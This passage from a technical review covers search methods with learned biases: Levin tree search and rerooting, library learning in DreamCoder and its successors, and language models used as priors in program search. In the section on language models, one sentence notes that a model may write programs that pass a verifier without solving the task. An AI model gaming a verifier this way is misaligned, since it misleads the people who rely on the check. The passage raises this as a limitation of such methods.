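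Combining simple contexts can be powerful because each can rule out bad moves. In a maze example from the paper, no single context gives any move a probability above 1/3. Some contexts make moving into a wall unlikely, another makes turning back unlikely, and together they give the one sensible move a probability close to 1.

The table compares the average number of expansions on the same three puzzles:

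| Puzzle | LTS with a neural network | PHS* | LTS with context models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 2,640 | 1,522 | 2,132 |
| *The Witness* | 520 | 782 | 103 |
| 24-puzzle | solved only 9 of 1,000 | 2,867 | 5,667 |

Context models also run much faster. On Sokoban, they took 0.12 seconds per level, compared with 19.5 seconds for LTS with a neural network on ordinary processors.

For Rubik's Cube, each context covers the colors and orientation of only two of the small pieces. The trained policy solved all 1,000 scrambled test cubes, averaging 498 expansions and 16 milliseconds per cube. An earlier neural-network system, DeepCubeA, needed about 600,000 expansions and 24 seconds. But DeepCubeA was designed to find short solutions, and its solutions averaged 21.5 moves, compared with 81.7 for the trained policy.

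Convexity guarantees the best scores only for a given set of contexts and solution paths. People still have to choose the contexts, and a different solution to the same training problem might have led to a better policy. Orseau and colleagues also proved that, if problems arrive one at a time, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed scores by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of problems. This bound also depends on the steepest slope of the loss seen so far, which can be huge when a solution has a low probability. The experiments used repeated rounds of training instead, so the result may not apply to them exactly.

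### Starting a search at every node

Even with a good policy, LTS can be slow to find long solutions, because multiplying the probabilities of all the moves can give a very small number. People often avoid this problem by reaching an intermediate goal and then planning the next stage from there. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, built this idea into LTS. Their algorithm, √LTS (pronounced "root-LTS"), starts a new search at every node it visits and divides its effort among these searches. A function called the rerooter gives each starting node a weight, which determines its search's share of the effort.

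√LTS also uses a more accurate cost. The proof of the LTS bound counts a node several times if several leaves lie below it. √LTS avoids most of this double counting by replacing d/π with the sum of 1/π over all nodes on the path, including the root. For a solution at depth 10 with probability 0.5 per move, the bound becomes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 expansions.

Suppose a solution lies at depth 50, and the path to it passes through recognizable milestones at depths 10, 20, 30 and 40. The rerooter gives the root and the milestones a weight of 1 and all other nodes 0. If each correct move has probability 0.9, getting from one milestone to the next costs at most

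1 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9² + … + 1/0.9^10 ≈ 19.7

expansions. Five searches share the effort equally, so the total is at most 5 × 19.7, or about 98. A single search from the root has a bound of about 1,930 by the same cost.

A rerooter may also mark nodes that don't lead to a solution, and each of these takes an equal share of the effort. The table compares the bounds for the same solution when the search visits five marked nodes, all on the correct path, and when it visits 1,000, only five of which are on that path. The root counts as a marked node.

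| Search | Probability 0.9 per move | Probability 0.5 per move |
|---|---|---|
| LTS from the root only | 1,930 | 2.3 × 10^15 |
| √LTS, 5 marked nodes | 98 | 10,235 |
| √LTS, 1,000 marked nodes | 19,700 | 2 million |

If the policy is already good, misleading milestones can slow the search more than rerooting speeds it up. If the policy is poor, even a rerooter that is wrong 99.5% of the time helps greatly. In the best case, q starting points reduce a search of T expansions to on the order of q × T^(1/q) expansions.

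If the number of marked nodes has no limit, √LTS with equal weights may never find the solution. Orseau and colleagues solve this by giving the k-th marked node a weight of 1/k. The weights of q nodes then add up to at most 1 + ln q, and the bound is at most 1 + ln q times that of LTS. For 1,000 marked nodes, this factor is about 7.9.

They also proved that no search method can do much better in general. In a tree with two moves per position, if there are *q* marked nodes and the solution may lie anywhere within *a* moves below any of them, every method needs at least (*q* + 1) · 2^(*a* − 1) expansions on average. The bound for √LTS is within a factor of 4 of this.

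### Where the milestones come from

The 2024 paper left open how to obtain a good rerooter. Tuero, Buro and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, tested three designs:

- **Clustering.** The program groups the positions found so far into densely connected clusters, such as the positions within one room. A node's weight is 1 divided by the approximate size of its cluster, so a newly discovered region gets more effort.
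- **Heuristic.** A network estimates the remaining distance h, and a node's weight is e^(−α · h/h₀), where h₀ is the estimate at the root and α determines how strongly the search favors nodes that seem close to a solution.
- **Hybrid.** The weight is the sum of the other two.

Tuero and colleagues proved that a hybrid can use whichever signal is better on each stretch of the path. The overhead is at most about a factor of 2 if both signals contribute equal total weight, and it grows if one signal dominates.

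The tests used Sokoban and three other grid puzzles. In BoulderDash the player collects diamonds and keys, in CraftWorld they make items from raw materials, and in the third puzzle they visit a set of cities and return to the start. The table gives average expansions on the test problems. The subgoal method is a form of PHS* in which a separate network generates intermediate positions to aim for.

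| Method | BoulderDash | CraftWorld | Sokoban | City tour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTS | 195,451 | 306,224 | 1,914 | 217 |
| Weighted A* | 481 | 1,888 | 1,201 | 180,381 |
| PHS* with subgoals | 360 | 1,413 | 1,631 | 46 |
| √LTS, clustering | 131 | 8,803 | 2,579 | 84 |
| √LTS, heuristic | 92 | 2,515 | 2,627 | 55 |
| √LTS, hybrid | 93 | 1,348 | 1,736 | 56 |

LTS solved only 10 of the 100 BoulderDash test problems, while the other methods solved all of them. This gap probably comes from training as well as search, because a method that solves few training problems has little to learn from. On Sokoban, where LTS learned a good policy, two of the three rerooters made the search slower, and the hybrid improved on LTS by only 9%. Tuero and colleagues suspect this is because Sokoban's positions don't form clear clusters.

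Rerooting had a clearer advantage over subgoals in BoulderDash as dirt filled more of the squares. Dirt is irrelevant to the task but greatly increases the number of possible positions. At 30% dirt, the subgoal method solved only 11 of 10,000 training problems before time ran out. At 50%, the heuristic and hybrid rerooters still solved more than 99.8%, while the clustering rerooter solved only about 6%. The heuristic rerooter also needed fewer expansions than the more complex hybrid at every level of dirt.

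### Searching over a language model's reasoning steps

A language model can also serve as the policy, because it already gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. In Tree of Thoughts, a model proposes several alternatives for each reasoning step, and a search algorithm decides which to continue. The algorithm is commonly depth-first search or beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial answers at each depth. Both usually require additional queries to the model to rate each step.

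*Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving with Bounded Language Model* (Pendurkar and Sharon, 2026) used LTS instead. The probability of a reasoning step is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the short pieces of text the model generates, so LTS can rank steps without prompting the model to rate them. LTS can also leave a branch sooner than depth-first search, which may explore everything below a step with probability 0.51 before trying an alternative with probability 0.49.

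This version keeps less of Levin's guarantee. The model can't list every possible next step, so the program samples up to three. The bound covers only the answers in the sampled tree. If sampling misses a necessary step, LTS can't find the solution however long it runs.

The search also has no verifier, so it stops at the first complete answer, and the researchers check correctness only afterward. The theorem therefore bounds the time to reach an answer that may be wrong.

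Even that bound may be too loose to be useful. Suppose an answer has four steps of 20 tokens each, and every token has probability 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of about 0.0002, so the bound is about 18,000 expansions. But if the search samples at most three children per node, the tree has at most 121 nodes down to depth 4, which is a far tighter limit than the theorem gives.

Pendurkar and Sharon compared the methods on planning how to stack blocks (Blocksworld), logical deduction (PrOntoQA) and sorting five numbers by swaps. They used four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and set the budgets high enough for depth-first search to reach an answer every time. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

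| Task | LTS | Depth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 steps | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Blocksworld, 4 steps | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Blocksworld, 12 steps | 6.5% | 0.0% |
| PrOntoQA | 70.4% | 49.0% |
| Sorting | 47.0% | 47.0% |

LTS was at least as accurate as depth-first search in all 28 combinations of model and task, though many of the differences were small. In separate tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, beam search did about as well as LTS on two-step Blocksworld problems but worse on four-step ones. Depth-first search did slightly better than LTS on the four-step problems at a budget of 15 generated steps, because it tends to reach a complete answer sooner. Part of LTS's advantage at small budgets comes from how Pendurkar and Sharon counted queries. On Blocksworld and PrOntoQA, the other methods used twice as many queries per step, because they also had the model rate each step.

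## How does library learning reuse earlier solutions?

Library learning finds pieces of code that several earlier solutions share, turns each piece into a named function, and adds it to the language for later searches. Later solutions can then be much shorter, so a search reaches them sooner. However, each added function gives the search one more option at every step. DreamCoder, the best-known system of this kind, benefited greatly from its libraries. Libraries built by language models have helped less. Studies have measured little reuse of their functions and almost no advantage over simpler methods that use the same amount of compute.

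### What a new function saves and costs

Suppose a language has 20 built-in instructions, called primitives, and each is equally likely at every step. There are 20^12, or about 4 × 10^15, programs that are 12 primitives long. A machine that tests a million programs a second would take about 130 years to try them all.

Adding one function that replaces nine of those tokens shortens the program to 4 tokens chosen from 21 symbols. There are 21^4, or 194,481, such programs, and the same machine can try them all in a fifth of a second.

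Adding the new function makes a 12-token program that doesn't use it (21/20)^12, or about 1.8, times less likely. This reduction is small, but it grows quickly with the size of the library. Adding 100 useless functions to the original 20 primitives would make the same program 6^12, or about 2 billion, times less likely. Adding the useful function as well would still be worthwhile, because a 4-token program that uses it would be one of 121^4, or about 214 million, programs, which take less than four minutes to search.

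*DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes the difficulty of a search as roughly breadth^depth, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of functions with a high probability at each step. A library reduces depth but increases breadth.

### The compression objective

Measuring program length in bits turns this trade-off into a rule for choosing functions. With b equally likely symbols, a program of n tokens takes n · log₂ b bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of candidates. A library that shortens the solved programs in bits would therefore have made them faster to find.

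If this were the only aim, the best library would store every solved program whole. Each old task would then have a one-token solution, but new tasks would gain nothing. The remedy is to count the library too, and choose the one that minimizes

size of the library + total size of the solved programs written with it

Suppose two 12-token programs share the nine tokens from the example. The table compares three libraries for them.

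| Library | Tokens in the library | Tokens in the two programs | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 104 bits |
| The shared function | 9 | 8 | 75 bits |
| Both programs stored whole | 24 | 2 | 116 bits |

If only one program contained the nine tokens, the function would increase the total from 52 bits to 57. A function has to be useful in at least two places to make up for the bits its definition adds.

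The library that gives the smallest total is also the most probable one given the solved programs, if shorter libraries are more probable to begin with. This is because a program's size in bits is minus the logarithm of its probability. But a library that compresses past solutions well helps with a new task only if that task has something in common with the old ones.

### How DreamCoder works

In 2013 Eyal Dechter and colleagues published a forerunner of DreamCoder that alternated between searching for programs and moving their shared parts into a library. DreamCoder adds a way of rewriting programs to expose what they share, and a neural network that guides the search. It repeats three phases:

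1. **Search.** For each training task, DreamCoder tests programs in order of decreasing probability according to the network. It keeps up to five of the most probable solutions for each task.
2. **Compression.** It rewrites these solutions in equivalent forms, looks for shared parts, and adds the functions that most improve the compression objective. It stops when no further function improves it.
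3. **Training.** It trains the network to look at a task's examples and predict which functions the solution will use.

Rewriting is necessary because shared structure is often hidden. Suppose one program doubles every number in a list and another subtracts 1 from every number. Both go through the list in the same way, but the code that does this also contains the operation on each number. DreamCoder can rewrite x + x as "apply the function z + z to x", and x − 1 as "apply the function z − 1 to x". The two programs then differ only in the function they apply. The part they share is *map*, a standard function in functional programming that applies any given function to every item in a list.

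In this example there are about 10^14 possible rewritings, which would take centuries to list. DreamCoder stores them in a data structure in which equivalent programs share their common parts. The structure needs about a million nodes and takes minutes to build. DreamCoder limits its growth by considering only rewritings within three evaluation steps of the original program.

In the training phase, 100 to 200 tasks are too few to train a large network, so DreamCoder invents more. It assembles a random program from the library, runs it to produce a task, and then searches for the most probable program that solves this task. The network learns to predict that solution. Half of the training examples come from these invented tasks, which Ellis and colleagues call dreams, and half from real ones. As the library improves, the random programs become more like real solutions, which makes them more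 useful for training. A better network then solves more tasks, so the compression phase has more programs to compress.

### What DreamCoder learned

DreamCoder learned to sort lists by building on functions it had already learned. It first learned to filter a list, then used this to find the largest number, then the nth largest, and finally to sort. Its sorting program makes five function calls and took less than 10 minutes to find. The same program has 32 calls when written with only the original primitives, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10^72 years.

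The DreamCoder experiments covered eight domains: list processing, text editing, drawing, building block towers, text patterns, curve fitting, physical laws and basic recursive programming. On 108 text-editing problems from a 2017 competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before training and 79.6% afterward, with a limit of 10 minutes per problem. The competition's best program solved 82.4% with an hour and 8 processors per problem. With the same resources, DreamCoder solved 84.3%, even though it used one learned library for all the problems instead of the hand-made primitives that the competition supplied for each.

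DreamCoder searched for 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, starting with arithmetic and general list functions. It first learned vector operations, then a general form of the inverse-square law, and after eight cycles it had found 93% of the laws.

Comparisons with simpler versions of DreamCoder show that both the library and the network matter. In drawing and tower building, the full system solved nearly 100% of the test tasks, while versions missing either part and rival methods solved at most 60%. Ellis and colleagues also report that systems with deeper libraries, in which functions call other learned functions, tend to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.79). This is weaker evidence because their data include many stages of the same training runs, and both depth and success tend to rise during training.

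DreamCoder's training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. Its hardest test of generality took about five days on 64 processors, or more than 7,000 processor-hours. In that test, DreamCoder started from a small set of primitives from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, solved all 20 introductory programming exercises, and rediscovered *map* and other standard functions. The primitives already included a general form of recursion, which is hard to discover by search.

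### Finding shared functions faster

Considering every rewriting of every solution takes too much computation when the programs are long or numerous. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduces Stitch, a tool that avoids most of this work. Stitch builds candidate functions from the outside in, leaving holes for the parts it hasn't chosen yet.

One of their examples has three programs containing these expressions:

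- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + x)
- 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))

The partial function "3 + ?" fits four places, including the small 3 + x in the second expression, and the code in these places has 24 symbols in total. Any function Stitch makes by filling in the "?" can't fit anywhere else, so it can save at most 24 symbols. If Stitch has already found a function that saves 25, it can discard "3 + ?" and every way of completing it. In this example, the best function is 3 + a × b, which fits one place in each expression.

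Bowers and colleagues found that Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's compression phase and used about a hundredth of the memory. Its libraries usually compressed programs at least as well as DreamCoder's. On eight sets of drawing programs too large for DreamCoder's method, Stitch made unseen programs 2.6 to 11.6 times smaller. Its average running time for each set was about a minute or less.

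Stitch by itself compares code as written, so it can't treat 2 + 1 and 1 + 3 as two cases of adding 1. *babble* (Cao, Kunkel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user supply equations such as a + b = b + a. It stores all the equivalent forms of each program compactly, then compares pairs of fragments and builds the most specific pattern that fits both. For 2 + 1 and 1 + 3, that pattern is X + 1. The pattern X + Y also fits, but a function based on it would need two arguments at every call, so it would compress the programs less.

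Small differences in code can have a large effect on what a tool finds. Cao and colleagues took three programs that draw polygons, totaling 208 symbols. Introducing a function that draws a polygon of any size reduced the total to 72. Two of the hexagons included an instruction to scale the figure by 1, which doesn't change the drawing. Removing it shortened the original programs to 196 symbols, but a tool that compared code as written could no longer identify scaling as common to every polygon, and its best total rose to 81. Given the equation that any figure equals itself scaled by 1, babble still reached 72.

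babble compressed DreamCoder's own compression problems better than DreamCoder did and ran 10 to 100 times faster, using one processor core where DreamCoder used eight. It compressed a set of 250 drawings of nuts and bolts from 19,009 symbols to 2,059 without equations and to 1,744 with them.

Both tools speed up only the compression phase, so DreamCoder would still have to find the solutions and train its network. The results also measure how much smaller programs become, which only indirectly indicates how many new tasks a search could solve with the library.

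### Comparison with OOPS

OOPS and DreamCoder both make later solutions shorter by letting them call earlier code, but they differ in almost every other respect.

| | OOPS | DreamCoder |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Whole successful programs | Functions shared by several solutions |
| How it chooses | It freezes the first program that succeeds | It adds the functions that compress best |
| Can old code change? | No, though new programs can edit copies | Yes, it rewrites old solutions to use new functions |
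| Calling stored code | At least two tokens, and more for many later programs | One new symbol, plus any arguments |
| Effect on programs that don't use stored code | Their probability stays the same | They become less likely |

Ellis and colleagues built versions of DreamCoder that added whole solutions to the library as new functions, without compressing them, which is close to how OOPS stores code. DreamCoder itself solved more test tasks than these versions did. This supports storing shared parts instead of whole programs, but it doesn't test OOPS directly, because OOPS doesn't add a new symbol for each stored program.

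DreamCoder keeps part of Levin's guarantee. Because probabilities sum to at most 1, at most 1/p programs can have probability p or higher. A search in order of decreasing probability therefore reaches a program with probability p within 1/p tests, though this bound ignores how long each test takes. More importantly, p is the probability under the current library and network, which can fall far below the original probability. Adaptive Levin search carries the same risk, but OOPS's frozen programs do not. Reserving half the time for the original language would limit the slowdown to a factor of 2.

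The researchers seem to have reached the idea separately from OOPS. Ellis and colleagues describe DreamCoder as combining research on learning programs for many tasks at once with research on neural networks that guide program search. Bowers and colleagues trace library learning to work from 2013 onward, beginning with Dechter's. Neither group presents OOPS as a starting point, though it could still have had an indirect influence.

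### Adding a language model

A language model can propose solutions that a search from simple primitives would take far too long to reach. *LILO* (2023), by Gabriel Grand and colleagues, uses a language model to suggest programs alongside DreamCoder's search, and still extracts the shared functions with a symbolic tool. It also writes documentation for these functions, which can help a language model use them.

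*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) reports that LILO scaled better than DreamCoder and found better solutions. But it also cites a 2024 study by Wen-Ding Li and Kevin Ellis, DreamCoder's lead author, in which a language model without a library did significantly better than LILO. Li and Ellis trained the model further on programming tasks and sampled many programs from it.

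Language models have also changed how researchers measure compression. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) warns that minimizing the number of tokens can produce code that is short but unnatural and hard to extend. It therefore measures a program's size as its negative log probability under a language model. By this measure, a long but predictable program can be smaller than a short, cryptic one.

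This also changes how much a named function can raise a program's probability. In the language with 20 equally likely primitives, replacing nine tokens with one makes a program about 24 billion times more likely. If a language model writes each of the nine tokens correctly with probability 0.9, it writes all nine correctly 39% of the time, so a named function could make the program at most 2.6 times more likely.

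### Do language models reuse their libraries?

*Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems for mathematics whose papers had reported better results from learned libraries. LEGO-Prover uses a language model to write formal proofs and stores lemmas, small proven results, for later proofs. TroVE answers mathematical questions by writing Python programs and stores functions that it might reuse.

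Researchers searched the published logs of LEGO-Prover's successful proofs for the text of each lemma. They counted a lemma as reused if it appeared in the solutions to at least two problems. The system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 were ever supplied to the model for a successful proof. Only one of these was reused word for word, and only once. When the researchers searched for the lemmas' names instead, which allows for small changes to the text, they found six that were reused, each once.

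Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran TroVE because its logs weren't public. Over 3,201 questions, it kept only 15 functions. Correct answers reused two of those functions a total of three times; one tests for perfect squares and the other for prime numbers.

LEGO-Prover solved only one problem fewer when it couldn't share lemmas between problems, though the test covered just 12 problems. TroVE did better in three of the four subjects tested when it couldn't use its library but still had the same 15 attempts per question.

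Lemmas could still be useful as examples to imitate, as the LEGO-Prover paper had suggested. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tested this by measuring how much of each lemma's text appeared, in order, in the finished proofs. The lemmas supplied to the model as it wrote the proofs did resemble parts of individual proofs. But they were no more likely to resemble parts of two different proofs than lemmas that LEGO-Prover had written but not supplied.

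They then compared LEGO-Prover with the simpler method of prompting the model directly for a proof. Each LEGO-Prover attempt took about 6 times as much computation, or 14 times as much with the model o3-mini, because the system also uses computing time on its library. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and share of the test problems | Direct prompting | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
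|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover seemed better until the comparison took cost into account.

Sesterhenn and colleagues found much the same for TroVE. Its creators had reported 20% accuracy, compared with 12% for a model without a library. But the model without a library had probably answered each question only once, while TroVE made 15 attempts and chose the most common answer. With 15 attempts, the model without a library reached 24%. Correcting an error in TroVE's code raised its accuracy to 25%, but the remaining difference between the two was not statistically significant. This study shares an author with the original criticism, so it isn't fully independent.

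These results don't rule out that language models can learn useful libraries. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE have little in common beyond what Python's standard libraries already provide. DreamCoder's tasks shared much more structure, and its starting languages lacked many of the functions those tasks needed.

### Skill libraries for agents

AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools, now often keep libraries of "skills", which can be programs or written procedures. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of 100 related tasks, with feedback after each one. In a comparison using GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 on tasks in law, finance and healthcare, agents that started afresh on each task averaged 0.469 out of 1. Agents that could see their earlier work and feedback averaged 0.585,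 and those that also maintained a skill library averaged 0.582.

The agents therefore learned from experience, but on average the library added nothing to what they gained from seeing their earlier work. Agents with libraries did better in five of six comparisons on tasks with one exact answer and tied in the other, but they did worse in five of six on open-ended tasks, perhaps because they followed old procedures too closely. In a separate comparison, the weaker model GPT-4o built larger libraries than GPT-5.3-Codex but used the skills in them less often.

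Guan and colleagues gave agents with and without skill libraries the same tasks and feedback, but didn't equalize how much computation they used. Writing and revising skills takes extra computation, so a comparison with equal computation might have favored the agents without libraries.

Some newer systems do reuse what they store. *Skill-Pro* (2026) reports higher reuse rates than other memory methods on familiar tasks, on new or harder ones, and when a different language model uses the stored skills. But a high reuse rate doesn't show that a library saves work, because an agent may call a skill that it could have written again just as easily. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) adds that the benefit of a whole library can't be found by adding up the benefits of its individual skills. It also argues that any claim of an advantage at equal resource use must count resources the same way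 on both sides, and that the work of building the library raises the same question of how to count.

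## Are language models a learned bias for program search?

A language model can serve as the bias in a program search, because it assigns every program a probability and has learned from existing code which programs are likely to be useful. Sampling programs from a model until one passes a verifier resembles Levin search, and a good model can make the search many thousands of times faster. But plain sampling lacks Levin's guarantee. It also depends heavily on the verifier, because a model that is good at satisfying the verifier may write programs that pass without solving the task.

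### Sampling compared with Levin search

A language model writes a program one token at a time, and the program's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The token probabilities depend on the prompt, so the bias changes with the task. The simplest search samples a program, runs it and repeats until a verifier accepts the output.

If each sample is correct with probability p, the search needs 1/p samples on average. Here p is the total probability of all correct programs. The expected time is t/p, where t is the average time to generate and test a candidate, whether correct or not. Levin's bound has the same form, but its p is the probability of a single correct program and its t is that program's running time.

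Suppose a candidate takes one second to generate and test. If p is 10^(-6), the search takes a million seconds on average, or about 11.6 days. If training raises p to 10^(-2), the average falls to 100 seconds, which is 10,000 times faster, as if the solution had become 13.3 bits shorter. Even if the better model took ten times as long per candidate, the search would still be 1,000 times faster.

### Where the correspondence breaks down

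Most systems stop after a fixed number of samples, whereas Levin search has no such cutoff. With 6,000 samples, the chance of finding a correct program is about 0.6% if each sample has a probability p = 10^(-6) of being correct, and success is almost certain if p = 10^(-2).

Sampling also produces the same programs repeatedly. Suppose a model gives one wrong program a probability of 0.9 and the correct program, the second most probable, a probability of 0.01. Testing programs in order of probability would find the correct one on the second try. Sampling would take 100 tries on average, and about 90 of them would produce the same wrong program.

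Levin search limits each program's running time according to its probability, whereas a plain sampler runs each program to the end. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, by Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto of Amazon Web Services, gives an example in which running to the end takes infinite expected time. Each run reaches the answer within 100 steps with probability 0.99 and otherwise continues forever. Restarting after every 100 steps reduces the expected time to about 101 steps. A fixed time limit works here only because we know how long a successful run takes, and a limit that is too short would rule out every correct program.

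A language model may also give a correct program almost no probability. If it gives one necessary token a probability of 10^(-12), the expected time to find that program is a trillion times what it would be if the token had a probability of 1. Many systems never sample the least likely tokens, which can reduce the program's probability to zero.

Reserving 1% of the time for ordinary Levin search, with a fixed bias such as 2^(-l(p)), would restore asymptotic optimality. The combined search would take at most about 1.01 times as long as the model's search alone, and at most 100 times as long as Levin search alone. In practice, Levin search could find only very short programs in its share of the time. On the supercomputer from the earlier example, 1% of a year is enough for programs of about 58 bits.

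The model's own share of the time also needs a better schedule. Levin tree search over tokens and the Luby restart schedule both provide one. Achille and Soatto also consider sampling each run with probability proportional to its original probability divided by its running time. This achieves the right expected time with one run at a time, but the model would have to predict how long each run will take.

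### How much can past data speed up a search?

Achille and Soatto measure search time in a way that applies to both programs and language models. A trajectory h is one complete run, such as the reasoning tokens a model writes before its answer. They divide its number of steps, T(h), by its probability, ν(h), which is similar to the ratio used in Levin tree search. The proper time is the smallest value of T(h)/ν(h) among trajectories that reach the solution.

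Dividing running time by probability prevents lucky guesses from looking like fast algorithms. A search for a 20-bit password may have to try 2^20 candidates. A program that guesses the first 10 bits at random has only 2^10 candidates left to try, but its guess is right in one run out of 2^10. The proper time is about 2^20 in both cases.

Achille and Soatto define a universal solver as a system whose proper time on any task is at most a constant factor longer than that of any other solver for the task. They prove that such systems exist. As in Levin search, the constant is large if the system gives the best solver a low probability.

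Their main theorem concerns learning. Let ℓ(h) = −log₂ ν(h) be the length of the solution in bits according to the model, and let ℓ(h|D) be its length after the model has learned from data D. Then

log₂(speed-up) = ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D)

The right-hand side is the information that the data and the solution share, as measured by the model. Each bit saved halves the search time, whether the information comes from training or from the prompt.

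As the paper acknowledges, the theorem follows from the definitions by simple algebra, because T(h) is the same before and after training and cancels out. The theorem quantifies the benefit of a given amount of shared information, but does not show whether training will extract it.

Achille and Soatto estimate the best possible gain by replacing the model's code lengths with Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the training data and the new solution are independent samples from a process q. The data can help only by revealing q, so log₂ of the speed-up is at most about K(q), the length of the shortest program for q. (The paper's theorem states an equality, but the derivation supports only "at most".) Learning can therefore help most when the process is complex, with many facts or methods that recur in different problems.

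For human text, the paper assumes that the information shared by two successive passages of n tokens grows in proportion to n^β, with β about 0.8. It concludes that, after training on n tokens, the speed-up for a solution of T tokens is

log₂(speed-up) = T^β − βT/n^(1−β)

For T = 10,000, the first term gives a maximum of about 1,585 bits. The paper says n should grow in proportion to T^(1/(1−β)), which is T^5, but its example uses T^1.25 and arrives at only 100,000 training tokens. The formula gives about 785 bits for that many tokens, half the maximum. Getting within one bit of the maximum would take about 10^20 tokens.

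These results assume a reliable verifier, new tasks that resemble the old ones, and a model that extracts all the useful information from its data. Achille and Soatto also point out that a system with unlimited free computation doesn't need to learn, because it can find every answer by brute force. They recommend penalizing time during training so that training favors learning reusable methods.

### Retraining a model on its own attempts

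*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) tests whether a search can improve its own bias. Its system, SOAR, writes Python programs for ARC, a collection of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid.

For each task, the model writes 3,000 programs and then makes 3,000 attempts to correct promising ones, using the outputs those programs produced. SOAR picks the answer by a vote among the programs, giving more weight to those that reproduce more of the example grids. It then retrains the model on selected attempts and searches again.

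Failed programs are useful for training too. A program that was meant to rotate a grid but reflects it is a correct solution to the task of reflecting the grid. SOAR replaces the intended outputs with the program's actual outputs to create a new task with a known solution.

The system went through four rounds on 400 training tasks, then two on 400 test tasks without access to their answers. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved.

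| Model | One attempt | 6,000 samples | Samples and corrections | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 1.00 | 5.63 | 14.25 | 36.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 1.50 | 12.88 | 25.25 | 44.38 |
| Mistral Large 2, 123 billion | 2.50 | 19.75 | 26.25 | 45.50 |

The last three columns all use 6,000 attempts per task, so the result in the final column comes from a better bias rather than a longer search. Retraining took a lot of compute, however, since each round required 2.4 million attempts per model.

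The models did not improve entirely by themselves, because the final versions learned from attempts pooled across five models and all the training rounds. Before the rounds on test tasks, the smallest model reached 33.0% with the pooled data, but only 19.9% when it learned from its own attempts in an early round. Much of its improvement may therefore have come from imitating larger models.

Pourcel and colleagues also found that the gains shrank over time. The programs for solved tasks became more alike, and those for unsolved tasks lost some variety after the first round. Like adaptive Levin search, a search that learns from its own output can narrow its bias too far.

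Combining the votes of all five models raised the score on the original ARC to 52%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private test set of ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, which runs the competition. SOAR's results are now useful mainly for comparing the same models before and after retraining.

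ARC scores also depend on the software around the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on the newest version, a set of interactive games, when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

### Guiding enumeration with a model's proposals

Calling a language model for every candidate program is slow, and models often make mistakes in unfamiliar programming languages. *NARCISSUS* (Hinnerichs, Dumančić and Yorke-Smith, 2026) instead gets a small set of programs from a model before the search begins. The system discards the parts that break the programming language's rules and turns recurring fragments into new instructions, much as library learning does. It then searches without calling the model again, favoring choices that appear in similar places in the model's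 programs.

On 100 ARC tasks in a specialized language with 320 rules, the results were:

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Enumeration without a model | 4 |
| The model's proposals alone | 13 |
| Search guided by how often proposals use each rule | 10 or 12, depending on the search method |
| NARCISSUS | 40 |

NARCISSUS also used a method that splits a task into cases and solves them separately, which may explain part of its advantage over plain enumeration.

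The system gives every rule a minimum score, so that poor proposals can't exclude a rule. This minimum mattered on 587 tasks that involve manipulating strings of bits, where the proposals alone solved only about 1%. NARCISSUS solved 350 of the tasks and unguided enumeration solved 302, while the two searches guided by rule frequencies solved 102 and 57.

Misleading proposals can make the search worse than unguided enumeration, which Hinnerichs and colleagues describe as the worst case. Their description is true if the proposals contain no information. With the settings they used, each rule's score lies between 1 and 4. When NARCISSUS picks rules at random according to these scores, misleading proposals can make each necessary choice up to 4 times less likely than in an unguided search. A program that needs ten such choices could become about a million times less likely. The other version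 of NARCISSUS keeps only the best-scoring partial programs, so it can discard the solution.

### Asking the user for more examples

Many programs can fit the same few examples. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses a language model's probabilities to choose which example to request next. The algorithm samples programs and groups those that give the same outputs on a set of test inputs. It then requests from the user the correct output for the input expected to reduce its uncertainty most, and stops when one group has more than half of the remaining probability.

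Suppose the correct group starts with probability P, at most 1/2, and every answer provides at least γ bits of information. The number of questions is then at most

log₂(1/(2P))/γ + 1

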